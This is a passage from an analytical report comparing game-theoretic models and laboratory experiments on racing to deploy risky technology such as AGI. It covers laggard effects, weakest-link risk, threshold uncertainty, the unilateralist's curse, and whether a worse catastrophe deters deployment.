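The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 57 percent. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the participant's first move. The effect reversed after participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned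 in advance to test for the effect. The experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks, but an experiment designed to test this could easily find otherwise.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, with the same private setback. Over the first five rounds, human participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

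Some models also responded to the maximum risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people changed their behaviour little or not at all.

Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five players to see how position mattered. With no instructions about its attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, as the laggard effect would predict. When the prompt described its company's executive as willing to take risks, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position. It chose Unsafe 84 percent of the time when leading and 86 percent when last.

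The instructions affected the models' choices much more than their position in the race did. Changing the executive in the instructions from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks, measured before the race, predicted almost nothing about how they played. A company that used such models to make decisions in a race might therefore determine how much risk they took with a sentence in the prompt.

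It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model with this weakness might fail to detect that it was behind. The seven models may have done better, but their choices alone cannot show whether they did.

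Position is also hard to interpret because Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so reckless players tend to become leaders. This can make leading look like a cause of recklessness and hide any tendency of laggards to gamble. Pham and colleagues suspect this explains GPT-5-nano's reversal, and the human data have the same problem. An experimenter could separate the two effects by starting randomly chosen players a few steps behind.

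## Caution as a matter of degree

States in the central model can only jump between whole capability levels, but many technologies let their makers loosen restrictions gradually, for instance by raising the yield of a bomb slightly. Polborn models this kind of choice by having each actor pick a point on a continuous scale. The top of the scale is full deployment, and everything between a harmless level and the top is partial deployment. The actors choose once, so nobody can wait for research to make the technology safer.

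### An unknown danger level

An actor's position on the scale is x. A higher x makes the technology both stronger and riskier. There may be a critical level, and if any actor reaches it, the catastrophe ruins everyone. Nobody knows where this level lies. F(x) is the probability that it lies at or below x. This probability is zero up to a safe level and rises beyond it. It stays below 1 even at the top of the scale because there may be no critical level, just as nuclear explosions turned out not to ignite the atmosphere.

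Since all actors face the same critical level, the overall disaster risk depends only on the highest x. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. In the central model, by contrast, every attempt adds its own risk.

If nobody triggers the catastrophe, the actors compete for a prize. Actor i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

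where N is the number of actors and α measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. When α is 1, each actor's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. An actor 10 percent stronger than its only rival then wins 52 percent of the time. It would win 57 percent of the time if α were 3, and 95 percent if α were 30.

The payoffs use Polborn's scale from earlier, with the catastrophe at −1 and losing at 0, but the value of winning, π_i, can now differ between actors.

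### Why the boldest actor decides for everyone

An actor that is less bold than one of its rivals can match that rival without adding any risk. Suppose the bolder of two actors runs a 5 percent risk, α is 3, and the other actor has chosen half the strength. The cautious actor wins one in nine of the races that end safely. If it matched its rival, it would win one in two, and the risk would still be 5 percent. Any actor that places any value on the prize will therefore match its boldest rival, so all actors choose the same x in every equilibrium where none of them randomises.

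What limits that common level is each actor's willingness to go beyond it. Moving up alone from x to a higher level y pays if

π_i × (increase in the chance of surviving and winning) > F(y) − F(x).

The actors here differ only in π_i. The one that values the prize most is therefore the first to deviate, and if it has no incentive to do so, neither do the others. Suppose that α is 3, that risk is proportional to x, and that two actors each value the prize at a hundredth of the loss from the catastrophe. The lowest risk they can sustain in equilibrium is 0.7 percent. If one of them valued the prize at a tenth of the loss instead, the lowest risk would be 6.7 percent, and the cautious actor would go along with it. Persuading the cautious actor to care even less about winning would not lower that risk.

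Maximal recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, as noted earlier, since an actor that steps back alone only loses ground.

Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that people facing a weakest-link problem would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that they would reach it if they moved in turn. Rivals who watch each other nervously might not reach it. In the example with the 6.7 percent minimum, every common risk between that minimum and the maximum is also an equilibrium. If one actor raises its risk by mistake, the other has a reason to follow, and afterwards neither gains by going back alone.

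All this assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If a stronger version requires heavy investment, Polborn expects actors who care much less about the prize to fall behind, and a high enough cost can prevent escalation to full deployment.

### How much risk the actors accept

For a common level x below the maximum to be an equilibrium, a very small step beyond it must not pay. With π now standing for the highest valuation of the prize, Polborn's condition is equivalent to

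α × π × (N − 1)/N² ≤ ε(x) × (1 + π/N).

ε(x) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding the catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 percent. The left side is the benefit of being slightly stronger. For example, with two actors and an α of 3, a 1 percent increase in strength raises the chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points. The right side is the added danger multiplied by what the actor would lose, its survival plus its share of the prize.

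If risk is proportional to x, the lowest risk R that satisfies the condition is

R = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

The table sets π at 0.1. Its last column goes beyond Polborn's formula and checks steps of every size.

| | Two actors | Ten actors, small steps only | Ten actors, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| α = 30 | 41.7% | 21% | 34% |

The columns for ten actors differ because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Among ten evenly matched actors, one that becomes slightly stronger still loses most of the time, but one that becomes much stronger may not. When α is 3 and the common risk is 2.6 percent, an actor that doubles its strength also doubles the risk, to 5.2 percent. Its chance of winning a race that ends safely rises from 10 to 47 percent, and its expected payoff improves from −0.016 to −0.007. Such large increases stop being worthwhile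 only when the common risk reaches about 3.4 percent. With two actors, the formula is exact because small increases are the most tempting.

These risks are high for actors who value the prize at only a tenth of what they would lose in the catastrophe. When α is 30, two such actors can each expect a payoff of −0.39 at best, whereas each would have expected 0.05 if both had stayed at an equal, harmless level. The outcome can also be worse than those in the table. If full deployment carries a 30 percent risk, maximal recklessness becomes the only equilibrium for two actors once α exceeds 18. At that value, an actor with a 10 percent advantage in strength wins 85 percent of the time.

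### Complete safety unravels

Polborn assumes that F is smooth, meaning that its slope never jumps. The slope is zero everywhere below the safe level, so it must also be zero at the safe level itself. The first step beyond the safe level therefore adds almost no risk, while the gain in the chance of winning is already substantial. So complete safety is never an equilibrium, however little the actors value the prize. This is an inference from Polborn's assumptions, not a result he states.

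Suppose the risk is the square of the proportion by which the boldest actor exceeds the safe level. Exceeding it by 1 percent then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and exceeding it by 10 percent carries a 1 in 100 chance. With two actors, an α of 3 and a π of 0.1, an actor that takes the first 1 percent step gains about 0.00075 and loses about 0.0001. Its rival matches it, and either may then go a little further. Once both are about 3.4 percent beyond the safe level, neither gains by going further. They are not completely safe at that point, but the risk is only 0.12 percent. The final risk depends on how steeply the danger rises after its gentle start.

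In the central model, complete safety before mastery can be an equilibrium because even the weakest version carries a definite risk. At an enmity of about 0.09 (π = 0.1), the tied states in the running example can both wait, since even partial deployment causes the disaster in 1 of every 13 decisive attempts. If they could choose ever weaker versions, and the share of disasters among decisive attempts shrank towards zero as they did so, mutual waiting would fail at any level of enmity. It would survive if the weaker versions became useless as quickly as they became safe. A gap between doing nothing and the mildest useful version can therefore help rivals hold back.

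A sudden start to the danger has the same effect in Polborn's setting. Suppose the critical level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range from the safe level to some higher point, so that the risk begins abruptly. Complete safety is then an equilibrium for two actors with a π of 0.1 if the range is narrow enough, because each step adds more danger when the range is narrower. The range's width can be up to 14 times the safe level when α is 3, but only 1.4 times when α is 30.

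### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people hold back more reliably when they know where the danger begins. The participants were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

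When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the tenth faced a 93 percent chance of it. These groups contributed about 77 chips on average, although their members had proposed an average target of 166. When both the threshold and the size of the loss were uncertain, no group brought its chance of the loss below 80 percent.

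The incentives explain the difference. In a group that is on course to contribute enough, a member who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If everyone knows the threshold, the missing chip costs that member €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, the missing chip costs 15/W euros on average. Keeping it back therefore pays once W exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The students face a coordination game below that width and a prisoner's dilemma above it.

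Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 100 students at each of five levels of uncertainty.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
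| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Behaviour changed where the theory predicted, between widths of 10 and 20. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they should not count as a replication.

The students played this game only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. If the group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided the loss 90 percent of the time. Groups that knew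 only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance of avoiding the loss on average, much better than in the one-round game. Players in the longer game could see what others had actually contributed, which may have helped.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help, and the average chance of avoiding the loss was 38 percent. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly. The chance of avoiding the loss rose to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per condition this rise was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although this required only $2 more per person than an equal share of the expected threshold of $120.

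In these experiments, players won no prize for outdoing each other, and their contributions were added together, so one careless player did not set the risk for everyone. The experiments therefore test how uncertainty affects restraint, but not how rivalry does. The ranges also had sharp edges, unlike the smooth F in Polborn's model. With a smooth F, narrowing the uncertainty could bring rivals close to complete safety but never all the way, because stopping slightly short of it would add almost no risk.

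### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, the best equilibrium is worst with two actors. A single developer has nobody to beat and takes no risk. With ten actors and an α of 3, being 1 percent stronger adds only 0.27 percentage points to the chance of winning, compared with 0.75 for two, because each actor has nine others to overtake. The added danger to an actor's own survival does not depend on how many rivals would die too. Surviving is worth slightly less in a larger field, since each actor is less likely to win, but Polborn shows that the smaller gain from being stronger outweighs this as long as π is at most 1. His proof considers only small steps. In the examples above, the ranking also holds when an actor can leap ahead, but a larger field has less of an advantage.

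An earlier race model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), usually gives the opposite result. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Apart from the number of teams, it is Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. In both models, μ is the highest capability a team can have, and teams gain performance by giving up safety.

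When nobody knows any team's capability, the disaster risk is

1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n, where e is enmity. The table uses this formula and those for the other cases to show how the risk changes when the number of teams rises from two to five.

| What the teams know | μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9 | μ = 6, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 20% to 68% | 0 to 0 |
| Only their own | 49% to 74% | 2.1% to 0.5% |
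| Every team's | 49% to 73% | 8% to 19% |

Adding teams reduces the risk only when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. At an enmity of 0.5, adding teams starts to reduce the risk when μ exceeds about 3.8.

The reason Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Polborn is easiest to see in the case without information. A team that gives up a little safety gains the same chance of winning however many rivals it has. But only the winner deploys, so a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. A team wins half the time when there are two teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, so each team has less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, by contrast, an actor that goes too far causes the catastrophe even if it would have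 lost the contest.

Gan assumes that every laboratory's work adds to the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five, at which point the laboratories put as much of their computing power into research as the model allows. In these calculations, the total hazard at a given research effort is the same for any number of laboratories, and each laboratory accounts for an equal share of it. Each newcomer therefore reduces the share of the danger that any one laboratory controls, and adds a rival from whom that laboratory can take the prize. If the hazard per laboratory is fixed instead, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

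Polborn has since co-written a model, with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the number of rivals has the opposite effect to the one he found in 2025. In the newer model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the danger. The 2025 model has no fixed pool of resources.

Whether rivals should merge therefore depends on the source of the danger. If the risk depends only on the boldest actor, merging ten actors into two makes matters worse, although merging the last two would end the rivalry. If each developer adds its own risk, as in Gan's model, every merger helps.

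### When the boldest actor is simply mistaken

Extra actors can also make a catastrophe more likely without any rivalry, because each one might misjudge the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) formally sets out the argument behind Ord's description of the curse, given earlier in this report.

In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can launch a project alone. The project's true value is V, and each agent sees V plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. For a harmful project, let p be the chance that a given agent mistakenly thinks it is beneficial. The chance that at least one agent launches it is

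1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that the project goes ahead rises to about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. The formula assumes that the agents make their errors independently. If they all relied on the same flawed report, adding agents would raise this chance by less.

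The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been such an agent. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he came to think that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

In both Polborn's model and the curse, one bold actor exposes everyone to danger, but for different reasons. The agents in the curse want the same thing but disagree about the facts, so sharing evidence can help them. If five agents pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of launching the harmful project would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. Polborn's actors have no evidence to pool because they already agree about the risk. They differ in how much they want to win, so only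 a change in the stakes would alter their behaviour. Real rivals probably differ in both their estimates of the risk and their desire to win, and each may also believe that its own version is safer than the others'. A race makes such mistakes worse, because when one actor underestimates the danger and moves ahead, even rivals who judge it correctly have a reason to follow.

Agents who cannot communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cut-off when projects are as likely to be good as bad and errors in the estimates vary as much as the projects' values. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1. The four-agent rule cuts the chance of launching a project worth −1 from 50 to 9 percent, while a project worth +1 would still go ahead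 94 percent of the time.

Agents can also agree to take a vote or to follow an existing institution. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a project. If a worthwhile agreement to hold back needs four signatures, and each party has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will refuse to sign about half the time.

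Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that people who acted alone have often done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most others with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a strong pressure to conform may have offset the unilateralist's curse in the past. They suspect this pressure has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first.

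## Whether a worse catastrophe deters deployment

In most of the models so far, rivals take fewer risks when they have more to lose. For instance, mutual waiting is not an equilibrium for the tied states in the running example when their enmity is 0.25. If the disaster became twice as bad for them, while the payoffs from winning and losing stayed the same, their enmity would fall to 0.125. That is below the limit of 0.154, so mutual waiting would become an equilibrium.

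David Tan disagrees, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals deploy.

### Why the cost can cancel out

Two states race to deploy AGI in Tan's model. The state that deploys first becomes the leader and ends the race, and the other becomes the follower. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader I. With probability s the AGI is safe, and the leader collects its value minus any share k that goes to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

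Leader: (1 − k)sV − (1 − s)D − I

Follower: ksV − (1 − s)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − s)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V exceeds what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

I / [(1 − 2k)s].

The leader's own expected payoff is positive only if V also exceeds the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − s)D] / [(1 − k)s].

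Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the follower gets no share. In the last two rows of the table, the AGI is worth 100.

| | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival threshold | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| Payoff from deploying first | −130 | −330 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |

Deploying first is better by 70 in both columns. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys instead. Doubling D doubles the width of the region, from 250 to 500. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the gap does grow.)

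A higher chance of catastrophe deters deployment somewhat, because a less reliable technology is less likely to deliver the prize. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. But for an AGI worth 100, leading would remain better than following until the chance of safety fell below 10 percent.

A version of the argument for policymakers, published by the Lowy Institute, calls the alternative to racing "guaranteed defeat". Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster such as a financial crash set off by an AI trading system, would not by itself slow the race. It would raise the states' estimates of D, but the preemption threshold does not depend on D. A warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable.

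### An actor that thinks itself safer

The cancellation requires both states to expect the same risk whoever deploys. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, leading beats following by

s_own × V − I + (s_own − s_rival) × D,

where s_own and s_rival are the chances of safety it assigns to the two systems and the follower gets no share. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so fear of the catastrophe becomes a reason to deploy.

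When the catastrophe is this severe, even a small difference between a state's estimates of its own and its rival's chance of safety matters. If a state puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 79.5, its preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when D is 1,000, and to zero when D is 2,000. If it puts its rival's chance at 70 percent and D is 1,000, it would give up as much as 100 in payoff to deploy an AGI worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from deploying first.

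Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each presented their own company as a safeguard against less responsible developers. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, and a developer who is mistaken can act alone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The formula also applies to a state that thinks it is less careful than its rival. If the state puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 90 percent, it would rather follow than lead unless the AGI were worth more than 137.5 when D is 1,000, or 262.5 when D is 2,000. A worse catastrophe does deter such a state, but competitors rarely describe themselves as less careful than their rivals.

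### Models in which the cost deters

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a different conclusion from a model with a similar shared loss. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, each also loses c. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

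In the table, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Each cell gives one country's expected payoffs when c is 10 and when c is 30.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 60 / 60 | 34 / 14 |
| Country accelerates | 66 / 46 | 50 / 30 |

Accelerating is worth 16 to a country because it improves its chance of being first. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating also brings the cost c, so it pays when c is 10 but not when c is 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16 and a coordination game when c is above it. In general, the dividing line is

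c = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the first country does. The first country then gains 16 by accelerating at any value of c, so c cancels in the right-hand column, the same cancellation that Tan found. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe is.

That assumes one accelerating country is enough to bring the full cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If the second added more than 16 to the cost in this example, a country would do best to stay at baseline even if its rival accelerated.

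They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p and the countries meanwhile earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each country has to keep to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r,

where r is how much more a country earns per round under mutual caution than it would by accelerating alone. With c at 10, caution must earn at least 6 more per round if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, but only about 0.7 more if that chance is 10 percent. Small commercial rewards for caution can therefore sustain restraint while AGI is distant, but may fail when it is close. The countries' choices affect who develops AGI first but not how soon it arrives, which is a strange property for a strategy called acceleration.

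A post on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that if neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. Both then get 0. If one builds it, it loses control with probability p, which costs everyone D, and otherwise it gains W. Building against a rival that holds back is a mistake if

p > W / (W + D).

If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a coordination game once p exceeds 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The threshold does not depend on how much the sides fear losing, because neither side loses if neither builds.

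### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow one state, the frontrunner, to have greater capability than the other, the laggard. They show that increasing the harm from a catastrophe can deter the frontrunner long before it deters the laggard. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe causes harm C. W is now the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.

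If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage equivalent to 0.15 on the scale of Δ, the same number as the 15 percent risk it accepts. It then pays to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − own chance) − 1,

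and against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − own chance) − 1.

"Own chance" is a state's probability of winning when both states make the same choice. Applying the two conditions to each state divides the possibilities into four "worlds". The table shows where these worlds lie when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, first for evenly matched states and then for a frontrunner with an 88 percent chance of winning (Δ = 0.2).

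| World and stable outcome | Evenly matched | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion: only the laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A frontrunner with a clear lead gains little by racing, so a moderately bad catastrophe is enough to make it pause. The laggard has more to gain and keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Above that level, the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. If the states are evenly matched, C must reach 8.9 before they can both pause without trusting each other.

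A smaller prize also makes restraint possible in more cases. If the prize W is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause between evenly matched states becomes stable at a C of about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues base their assumption of a 15 percent risk on surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording of the question. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. The surveys do not establish 15 percent as the right figure, and the thresholds are sensitive to it. If racing carried a 30 percent risk, with a correspondingly larger gain in speed, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable at a C of about 0.6 or higher.

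### What happens if an actor waits

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens if an actor waits. Tan compares leading with following, and defines a follower as a state whose rival has already deployed. Tan includes no payoff for a world in which neither state has deployed.

In Tan's discussion of nuclear weapons, a state that refrains from a first strike keeps the status quo, worth about 0, as long as both sides could retaliate. Tan finds that the threshold for striking is (I + (1 − s)D)/s, where s is the chance that the strike succeeds. The threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war does deter. The formula is the same as the survival threshold for AGI when the follower gets nothing. D cancels in the AGI case because Tan assumes that waiting means being second, whereas waiting in the nuclear case preserves peace.

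Suppose instead that two states considering AGI also get 0 if both wait. Tan's payoffs cover only one deployment, so assume a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy. If V is 100 and D is 1,000, each state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −200 |
| State deploys | −130 | −165 |

If the states choose only once, mutual waiting is an equilibrium, because waiting is the best response to waiting. The same is true at every value of V between Tan's two thresholds. Above 12.5, a state would rather lead than follow, and below 262.5, it would rather that no state deployed than lead. The suicide region is therefore exactly the range in which the states face a coordination game.

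Above the survival threshold, each state does best to deploy, whatever the other does. When D is 1,000, an AGI worth 400 puts the states in a prisoner's dilemma. If D doubles, a lone deployer's expected payoff falls from 110 to −90, and mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium. Tan is right that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, but it also makes restraint possible in more cases.

D also affects how likely a rival's deployment can be before a state should stop waiting. In the example with V at 100, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 79 percent. This limit rises to 90 percent when D is 2,000 and falls to 46 percent when D is 500. D has no effect on the decision only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy. A warning shot could therefore slow a race by increasing D or by convincing each side that the other has also become frightened.

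The condition in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is the same as Tan's survival threshold, apart from the cost of deployment. The post and Tan's paper therefore agree on when a state would regret being the only one to deploy, but they disagree about whether a state can expect its rival to wait.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a severe enough catastrophe deters a state from racing even if its rival is certain to race. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, about 18 percent between evenly matched states in the case above, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing alone therefore lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 percent, so a state will pause if C is large enough. In Tan's model, the follower cannot reduce the risk this way, because the rival's deployment has already ended the race.

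### How an expected deployment undoes restraint

The payoff of 0 for mutual waiting is plausible only if the waiting lasts. If a state expects somebody to deploy eventually, waiting now means becoming the leader or the follower later, so the value of waiting also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Tan's assumptions make eventual deployment likely, because the chance of catastrophe shrinks by the same proportion in each year of research and approaches zero. If V stays at 100 and D at 1,000, and five years of research have brought the chance of safety to 80 percent, another 2.8 years would raise it to about 92 percent, and a leader would break even. From then on, a state would want to deploy even if its rival were willing to wait forever.

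Both states would do better to wait until that date than to deploy now. Each would have an even chance of leading, worth 0, or following, worth −82, for an average of −41. But a state that deployed one day earlier would be sure of leading. Losing a day of research would lower its payoff by less than 0.1, and it would avoid the even chance of −82. Its rival can make the same calculation and deploy two days early, and so on. Deploying before the rival stops being worthwhile only where leading and following have the same value, which happens at a 10 percent chance of safety with these numbers. Two states that have already reached 80 percent would therefore deploy at once.

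The argument depends on a state being able to gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Suppose instead that its rival cannot deploy for just over two years, by which time the chance of safety will be 90 percent. If the state waits, its expected payoff is −100 even if the rival is then certain to deploy and take everything, which is better than the −130 from deploying first now. It would wait whenever D exceeded 700. Tan accepts a version of this point, writing that a leader who knows its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time can go back to the survival threshold.

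Restraint can also last if there is no date from which to reason backwards. If research could never raise the chance of safety above 90 percent, deploying an AGI worth 100 would always have a negative expected payoff at a D of 1,000, so waiting indefinitely would be an equilibrium. At a D of 500 it would not be, because a leader would expect to gain 30 from deploying once research had reached its limit.

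The central model avoids the undercutting in another way. Its states also expect somebody to deploy eventually, but their knowledge grows in large steps at random times. A state that deploys before mastery therefore accepts a definite added risk of disaster, without knowing when its rival would otherwise have won.

### Choosing a weaker version

In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait. If they could also deploy partially, the severity of the catastrophe would affect whether they chose full or partial deployment, even when it could not stop them from deploying.

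Suppose a weaker AGI is worth 60 instead of 100 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe instead of an 80 percent chance. It costs the same to deploy, is ready at the same time and also ends the race. A leader's expected payoff is then 70 − 0.2D from full deployment and 44 − 0.1D from partial deployment. If mutual waiting is again worth 0 and a coin toss decides who leads when both deploy, each state's best response depends on D as follows.

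| Cost of catastrophe | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| D below 260 | Full | Full |
| D from 260 to 440 | Partial | Partial |
| D above 440 | Wait | Partial |

In the right-hand column, a worse catastrophe never leads a state to wait, but it makes the state choose the safer version. A state's expected loss is the same whether it leads or follows only if it would deploy the same version as its rival. The loss still differs between the versions that the state itself could deploy.

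The partial option also makes waiting harder to sustain, as it does in the central model. It raises the lowest D at which mutual waiting is an equilibrium from 350 to 440. If the weaker version might fail to win the race, partial deployment would be less attractive, and a state facing a reckless rival might choose full deployment at a higher D.

### Which game the AI race is

Analysts who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often argue that nobody could retaliate against a successful superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be unstable because a state could too easily break out of it and win a decisive advantage. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026 that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

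The lack of retaliation explains why a state would want to build if it expected its rival to build, but it does not show that the state would want to build if its rival held back. Ash's figure of 50 percent applies only if the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. That would be enough for a coordination game if they thought the catastrophe was at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

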